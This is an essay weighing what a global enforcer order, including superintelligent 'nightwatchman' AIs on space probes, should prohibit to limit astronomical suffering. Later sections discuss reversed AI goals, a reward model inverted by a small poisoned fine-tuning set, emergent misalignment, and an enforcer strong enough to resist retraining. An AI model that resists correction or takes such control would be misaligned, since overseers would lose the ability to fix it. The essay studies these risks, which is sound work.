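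Energy may not be much of an obstacle to a launch. According to Forethought's essay on path-dependence, minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small, very fast craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Accelerating one kilogram to 90% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in under two hours, not counting losses or the energy needed to brake on arrival.

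### What a moratorium on self-replicating probes would require

A moratorium that most countries obeyed would be of little use. If 200 governments and companies could each launch a probe, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given century, the chance of at least one launch would be 87%. A comment on *Space governance problem profile* lists a rogue von Neumann probe among the few dangers in space that call for a universal treaty with universal compliance. For as long as the moratorium lasted, inspectors would have to watch launch sites, very large lasers, factories beyond Earth, and any AI capable of running such a factory without people.

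The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space and requires them to supervise private missions, but it doesn't limit self-replication or regulate how settlers treat the minds they create. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine, 2026) argues that we can't rely on the treaty even for present problems.

A moratorium adopted on Earth would not bind any other civilizations in the galaxy. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) argues that civilizations would differ too much to agree on a moratorium. It also discusses copying errors, which could gradually turn some probes into predators that hunt the rest.

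*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilization could prohibit open-ended replication but still allow probes that never copy themselves or do so only within fixed bounds. A limit of ten doublings would let one probe become at most 1,024, but only if no copying error disabled the counter that enforced the limit. The probes it describes are small and carry archives, instruments and genomes. Someone worried about suffering would want a separate rule about the genomes, because even a single probe could use them to fill a planet with wild animals.

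A ban on human colonists would not be enough either, because machines will probably reach other stars long before people do. Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* notes that keeping a person alive in space costs about as much as it did 50 years ago, while probes have become steadily cheaper.

### What delay would cost

For a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, delay wastes resources that could have supported them, but the proportion wasted is small. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which implies that each year of delay loses at most about a billionth of the future's value. A wait of 10,000 years would therefore lose no more than about 0.001%.

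Somebody who values settlement as insurance would also count the risk of an asteroid impact in the meantime, which is about 0.01% over 10,000 years on the estimate Ćirković cites. Man-made disasters could add far more risk. But a moratorium on leaving the solar system could still let people settle Mars, which would provide part of the insurance.

For these people, waiting is worthwhile if it improves the expected value of the future by more than the risks it adds. Even if those risks were ten times the asteroid figure, an improvement of about 0.1% would be enough, and people could probably achieve more than that if they used the time well.

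Someone with strongly suffering-focused values gives little or no weight to the happy lives lost by delaying space settlement, and may agree with Torres that a longer delay is better. Delay would still do harm if enforcing it required an oppressive regime, or if it held back careful settlers while careless ones left in secret. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a rush of ungoverned settlement could make it much harder for humanity to agree on anything, including a period of reflection, but adds that delay is probably not the only strategy.

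### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals have focused on what settlers may own and who will supervise them. *How to make the future better*, the essay on practical steps in MacAskill's 2025 series, lists space governance as a priority, partly because somebody might seize unowned resources in the solar system. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommended scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its space governance supplement discusses property rights over space resources.

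Property rights might prevent a violent scramble, but they would make the first division of resources extremely important. Forethought's essay on path-dependence observes that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners may keep them forever, whether they arrived first or won an auction. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the AI Futures Project's scenario would make today's distribution of wealth permanent on a cosmic scale.

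Even an equal division of resources could go badly. Gloor mentions a future in which everyone, including a few sadists, receives astronomical resources to use as they like. If 10 billion people shared the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars equally, each would get ten. If one person in 10,000 were a sadist, sadists would own 10 million stars.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) tries to deal with such owners by developing an idea that the AI 2040 supplement mentions in passing. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, to enforce a short universal code. The code would protect property rights and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. Unusually, the ban on astronomical suffering is part of the paper's own proposal.

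The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony and would inspect how people used their computers and other resources. It would not let a probe leave unless the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman. Otherwise, the inhabitants could govern themselves as they wished. Forethought chose a local enforcer because a distant one would respond too late. News of an atrocity in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, and help would take at least as long.

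The proposal requires complete reliability, which no one can achieve today. With 100 billion star systems, even a failure rate of one in a billion would leave 100 without a working nightwatchman. That would be intolerable if a single system could destroy the universe. A failure to prevent suffering is easier to contain, since the other systems would still be protected unless the rogue system sent out probes of its own. Varying the designs would stop a single bug from disabling every nightwatchman, but Forethought points out that it would also raise the chance that at least one design was flawed.

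Forethought accepts that this would be a lock-in event. It wants people to decide on the code only after careful reflection, even if that delays the first launches, and it would let legitimate authorities update the code later. Updates would be slow, because collecting votes from across the Milky Way would alone take up to 100,000 years. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

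A ban on suffering would require the order to last longer. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of each other's reach, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest. It concedes that this would not prevent suffering risks. People inside an isolated galaxy could still torture each other, so a suffering-focused order would have to keep its nightwatchmen running.

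### The case for compassionate settlers

Ćirković points out that if humans refuse to expand and then die out, wild animals will go on suffering on Earth and on any other inhabited planets. Compassionate settlers might be able to help them. Gloor calls a failure to prevent such suffering an s-risk "by omission", but considers it less plausible than suffering caused by expansion. The universe looks empty, and settlers could help only if compassionate values were firmly in control.

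If self-replicating probes could fill the galaxy quickly, their apparent absence suggests that no other civilization has launched them. It is very weak evidence against animal life elsewhere, because animals don't build probes.

Whether space expansion would reduce expected suffering depends heavily on how common wild animals already are. Suppose they live around one star in a million, and careless settlers would bring equally miserable lives to one star in a thousand. Careless settlement would then add 1,000 times as much suffering as compassionate settlement could remove, so expansion would reduce expected suffering only if the settlers were more than 99.9% likely to be compassionate. If animals already lived around one star in a hundred, that threshold would fall to about 9%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

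Compassionate settlers might also keep worse ones out. In its essay on path-dependence, Forethought estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop civilization. If none did, there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together these estimates give roughly a 75% chance that somebody else would take humanity's place. By DiGiovanni's reasoning about replacement, human expansion would be the lesser evil if the others' expansion were more than about a third worse than humanity's. But it is hard to see how anyone could judge the values of a species that does not exist yet.

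A moratorium would hold back compassionate settlers as well as careless ones. Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years. If animals elsewhere have existed for about as long, waiting 10,000 years would add about 0.002% to the time they have already suffered. Meanwhile, astronomers could look for signs of life on other planets and find out whether there is anyone to help.

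## Whether a longer list makes the enforcer more dangerous

A nightwatchman that stops people from torturing digital minds must be able to look inside every computer in its colony and overpower every owner. Most of the other bans suffering-focused values add would also require more surveillance, judgement or force than a limit on training runs. Whoever controlled such an enforcer could use its powers to cause the outcomes the bans are meant to prevent.

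To create suffering on an astronomical scale, somebody would need control over most of the world's computers and enough force to crush resistance. Knowing exactly which systems can suffer would also help. An order with a long list of bans would have to give its enforcer all three, and if the enforcer turned cruel, nobody could stop it.

Giving more weight to suffering doesn't answer the objection that a longer list makes the enforcer more dangerous. Suppose the added bans prevent an expected b units of suffering but raise the probability of a cruel enforcer, who would cause L units, by r. The bans reduce expected suffering only if b is greater than rL. Weighting suffering more heavily multiplies both sides by the same amount, so it doesn't change the comparison. If b is 30 and L is 100,000, the bans increase expected suffering once they raise the probability by more than 0.03 percentage points,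 and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

However, only the extra risk counts against the added bans. The MIRI draft agreement already puts most advanced chips under inspection and permits attacks as a last resort, so a cruel ruler who captured that order would already have extensive powers. An added ban increases r only a little if inspectors could enforce it inside the buildings they already visit, but more if it gives them access to new places or new kinds of information.

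### Clusters, threats and private simulations

Large computing clusters are unusually easy to police. They fill big buildings, use a lot of electricity and run on chips that few companies can make. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay, describes computing power as perhaps the easiest ingredient of AI progress to monitor and regulate. It compares chip controls to the uranium controls that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which only nine states have today. The inspectors' main question, whether a training run exceeds 10^24 operations, is also simple.

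A threat can be a private message between any two agents. Suppose AI agents exchange 10 billion messages a day, ten of which are serious coercive threats, and a filter wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. The enforcer would have to find about ten threats among 10 million false alarms every day. Checking each flagged message for one minute would take more than 20,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would be reading private negotiations between governments. An AI could do this instead, but it would learn everybody's secrets.

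Policing private simulations requires even deeper access. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft could perhaps run 16 human-sized minds, so the enforcer would have to track individual chips, of which companies have bought millions. It would also have to see what each chip was computing and judge whether the program could suffer, though there is no accepted test for this.

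Leaving private computers alone is dangerous too. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, warns of the same danger on privately owned planets and galaxies where no rules restrain sadistic owners. Secrecy attracts sadists to such places and makes abuse there hard to police, so this ban probably offers the largest benefit and carries the largest risk of any on the list.

### Seizure by a cruel or fanatical ruler

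In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) study leaders with strong tendencies towards manipulation, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film of their deaths over and over. A ruler like this might go on hurting people long after all resistance had ended.

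Such people often seek power, and Althaus and Baumann think they may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. An enforcer with authority over the whole world would presumably attract them, and AI could make their rule permanent.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extreme ideologies may explain the atrocities better than personality does. But they also point to autocrats such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who seemed more benevolent and enacted relatively beneficial policies. These cases suggest that a ruler's character matters when institutions don't restrain it.

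The 2026 essay focuses on belief rather than personality. It defines ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. It counts 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths, and 266 million deaths in total. The ten worst episodes account for 68% of those deaths, and fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten. The two exceptions are the Congo under Leopold II, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War.

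These figures depend on a good deal of judgement. The essay uses its own classification of events and says it wasn't written by historians. It also leaves out accidental famines, factory farming and most of the Atlantic slave trade, which largely predates 1800. Including these would make greed and indifference look much more important. Deaths are also a poor measure of suffering. By the essay's estimate, the North Korean government has caused only a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but most of its 26 million people live in misery.

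The same paper reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment, of whom 1,084 passed the quality checks. Among those, 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey gave all three of these answers: people should create hell if it didn't exist, "forever" is the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and at least 1% of humanity deserves it. The samples were not representative, many people gave inconsistent answers, and in Pakistan only 13% passed the checks. Answering an odd question online is also very different from acting on the answer. Still, if an enforcer controlled every computer, one ruler who sincerely held these views could be enough to put them into practice.

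A long list would make it easier for such a ruler to establish total control. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an authoritarian government can become totalitarian mainly by strengthening its existing machinery of control, whereas a tyrant who takes over a democracy must first dismantle its checks and balances. An enforcer that reads messages and inspects private computers is machinery of this kind. Protest has not removed the worst regimes of the past. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge fell to foreign armies, which would not exist under a worldwide enforcer.

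A longer list also exposes the order to this danger for more years. The MIRI draft is supposed to end when AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but people will be able to torture digital minds for as long as there are computers. If the chance of a fanatical or cruel takeover is 0.1% a year, the total chance is 3% over 30 years and 26% over 300.

Giving the enforcer a humane purpose might not make it much safer. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites Indonesia in 1965–66, where between 500,000 and a million people were killed with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. The reader argues that a worldview can also be dangerous when its followers are confident that it is universal and benevolent. A campaign to abolish suffering could easily become dangerous in this way.

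Other suffering-focused writers put much less emphasis on cruelty. *S-risks*, a 2017 talk by a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), attributes only a tiny part of the danger to evil intent. Most of it would come from carelessness, from AI systems that create suffering because it is useful to them, and from conflict. The 2026 essay predicts that deliberate harm will eventually dominate, because technology will let powerful agents get whatever they want. If the 2017 view is right, bans on carelessly causing suffering prevent more harm and the loss from a sadistic ruler is a smaller part of the total, so the case for a long list is stronger.

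### How goals about suffering can backfire

Designers could try to keep cruel rulers out by giving the job to an AI with fixed goals, but the AI could turn out to be a near miss. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes two kinds of near miss. In one, an error reverses the AI's goals. In the other, people ask for a universe full of happy minds, but the AI gets the design slightly wrong and fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression or schizophrenia. The second would contain much less suffering, because the AI would not be aiming at suffering.

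An AI needs information about suffering to aim at it, and the information that lets it prevent suffering would also let it create as much as possible if its goal were reversed. The better it understands suffering, the worse a reversal would be. Suppose an ordinary future would contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A perfect AI could remove that millionth at most, while a reversed one would create the rest. On this simple calculation, teaching the AI to oppose suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal exceeds one in a million. Someone who wants to maximize happiness has less to fear from a reversal of that goal alone, because an ordinary future would contain little happiness to lose compared with what the AI could create.

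Reversals do happen in practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains why OpenAI's model still wrote fluently after a well-known bug reversed its reward. That reversal alone would usually have made the text incoherent, but the bug also reversed the penalty meant to keep the model close to natural language, and the two errors offset each other.

A small amount of bad data can have a similar effect. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area inverted its preferences in seven others. Reward models score another model's answers during training, so an enforcer trained on scores from the inverted model might learn to favour what its designers wanted it to prevent.

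Some of these errors are easy to correct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers suppressed the broad misalignment that bad code had caused, even when the answers came from a different subject. The authors don't claim that this would work for every kind of misalignment. The correction also requires somebody to notice the problem while they can still retrain the model, and an enforcer strong enough to resist every rival might be able to resist retraining too.

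Tomasik is unsure whether near misses are the worst danger. A slightly misguided AI might still avoid creating the most extreme agony, while an indifferent one would create it whenever it was useful. Human institutions also have near misses, as when Buddhist organizations buy birds to release them and hunters catch them again. But few humans would want to create as much suffering as possible, so human officials are probably safer in this respect. An AI is more likely to misunderstand what it is protecting, but human officials are easier for a dictator to replace or corrupt, so the two dangers favour different enforcers.

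### Fail-safe design

Gloor proposes making failures less terrible instead of relying on everything to go right. A superintelligence needs the right builders, the right values and much technical success to produce a utopia, but avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier. Gloor therefore wants researchers to identify the worst near misses and work out how to prevent them first, so that partial progress on alignment doesn't leave the world with an AI that is almost right.

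Gloor also suggests a backup goal, which should be simpler and less ambitious than the main one and would take over if the main one fails certain safety checks. For a stabilizing order, the backup might be to keep blocking superintelligence but stop making judgements about suffering. This application is an inference, and it shares the difficulties Gloor mentions: people with different values have to agree on the checks, and the backup has to start at the right moment.

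The 2017 talk suggests a cruder device, a superintelligence that shuts itself down after 1,000 years. The speaker calls this a toy example. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, but it would limit how long any suffering could last. If an enforcer shut itself down this way, its protection against everyone else's AI would also end.

Yudkowsky is mainly worried about extinction, but his Arbital entry on fates worse than death argues that builders should also keep AI designs well away from those fates, even if the probability of one is tiny. He argues that an AI powerful enough to save the world will always be close to one that could destroy it, much as a calculator that gives 34 is close to one that gives −34, so builders can only try to prevent that error. But most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill everyone. Producing something worse would require an AI that can identify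 extremely bad outcomes, and builders can stay far from such designs.

The entry would keep complete human values out of the AI by having it do limited tasks and avoid all side effects its operators haven't approved. Yudkowsky also considers repairing the decoy so that a sensible AI wouldn't delete it. The decoy could be a harmless kind of event that would happen at least once anyway, so the AI would not see its own aversion as the event's only cause. The aversion would have to be weak enough that preventing the event didn't displace the AI's other work.

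An AI built this way could not enforce a ban on suffering by itself. Designers could partly solve this by having the AI enforce rules about hardware and program types while human judges decided which programs were cruel. They could also use the entry's single label for death and worse fates, though according to the entry, an AI might still work out the distinction.

### Prohibitions built into AI systems

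Many bans might not need a police force if AI systems refused to help people break them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends making AI systems compassionate and cooperative, testing them for fanatical traits, and writing rules that forbid them to help with a coup. Developers could use the same methods to get a model to refuse to torture digital minds or make coercive threats. Inspectors would then check models at the large facilities where companies train them, and could leave private computers alone.

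This adds much less to the enforcer's power than reading everyone's messages would. It also leaves gaps, because the owner of a small cluster could retrain a model to be cruel, and someone could run a simulation without a clever assistant. If fanatics chose the rules, every AI would enforce their ideology, and a system designed to resist tampering would be very hard to correct.

### Dividing the enforcer's power

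An order could also require several independent bodies to approve any use of force. Suppose there are three, each with a 5% chance of falling under a cruel ruler's control. The chance that all three do is about 1 in 8,000. But if each can veto action, there is a 14% chance that at least one will be captured and stop the other two from acting against torturers. Requiring two votes out of three would reduce the risk of such a veto but increase the risk of abuse. And if all three relied on the same AI, one flaw could affect them all.

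In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader argued that the Mongols and the European colonial powers committed enormous atrocities mainly because they were so much stronger than their victims. Since anyone's values may change, this reader would spread power out even if its present holder is kind. A co-author replied that evenly matched rivals fight more, and that the years of American dominance after 1990 were unusually peaceful. Both arguments apply to a stabilizing order. Dividing it into rival armed powers would bring back the danger of war, so it would be safer to keep one system and divide the authority to act within it.

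A narrow mandate isn't safe either, because cruel rulers can do great harm without an enforcer. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* (2026) argues that aligning AI with present values could lock in society's neglect of suffering, and that fanatics could cause astronomical suffering even if they permanently controlled only 1% of the accessible universe. Suppose they were certain to get that 1% if nobody policed them. An enforcer that stopped them would still increase expected suffering if the chance of fanatics taking complete control of it was above 1%. Below 1%, the narrow mandate would be more dangerous.

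### Which bans people with different values could accept

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by Sotala and Gloor, describes preventing s-risks as an interest that many value systems share. But some bans would also prevent a lot of happiness, and the reasoning in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* implies that few people would accept those bans.

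Moral trade could widen the agreement. People with different values can each give up something that matters little to them for something that matters more. Suppose a planned expansion into space would create 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and safer methods would remove the suffering but reduce the happiness by 15%. The 15% comes from Gloor, who offers it only as an example of a tolerable reduction. A classical utilitarian would refuse the safer methods because they give up 15 units of happiness to prevent 5 of suffering. Someone who gives suffering 20 times the weight would value preventing it at 100 and so gain 85. The two could reach a deal if the second person offered something the utilitarian values at more than 10, such as dropping opposition to the expansion.

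Moral uncertainty has a similar effect within one person. Someone who gives an 80% chance to the view that suffering and happiness count equally, and a 20% chance to the view that suffering counts 50 times as much, could give suffering an average weight of 10.8. Preventing 5 units of suffering would then be worth 54, well above the loss of 15. Philosophers dispute whether moral views can be averaged like this. A person who followed the likelier view would still refuse.

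The table ranks the bans from the widest likely agreement to the narrowest. The ranking is an inference from these arguments. The 2026 essay proposes the first ban, a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being, but leaves open how to enforce it.

| Ban | Extra powers it needs | Who could agree | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate extreme cruelty | Few at monitored sites, very great ones on private computers | Nearly everyone except sadists and some fanatics | Would-be torturers; everyone else in lost privacy |
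| Catastrophic wars | Oversight of military AI | Both camps | States that expect to win; people whom outsiders might have rescued by force |
| Self-replicating probes, for a limited time | Control of launch sites and space factories | Both camps, if people use the time well | Would-be settlers |
| Making a cruel social order permanent | Power over governments | Both camps in principle | Rulers, and majorities that want certainty |
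| Threats to create suffering | Access to negotiations and commitments | Anyone with something to protect | People who would profit from threats; states that rely on nuclear deterrence |
| Creating AI that can suffer | Inspection of AI designs | Suffering-focused people and opponents of AI rights | Developers, users, and anyone who values happy digital lives |
| Suffering above a fixed ceiling | Constant measurement of every mind | Few people without strongly suffering-focused values | Anyone whose projects carry a small risk of suffering |

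The order could adopt only part of a ban. For example, inspectors could check training sites for cruel models long before anyone agreed to searches of private computers. A ban on sentient AI would be easier to accept if it expired unless governments renewed it, since people who value happy digital lives would face only a delay. They could also ask for something in return, such as a promise to permit happy digital lives once engineers can prevent miserable ones.

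Fanatics are the hardest people to bring into such a bargain. They may see any compromise as a betrayal, and their aims often conflict directly with other people's survival, so there is little to trade. The 2026 essay still suggests protecting them from acts they would find extremely bad, such as the gratuitous burning of holy books. Most other people would lose very little by agreeing.
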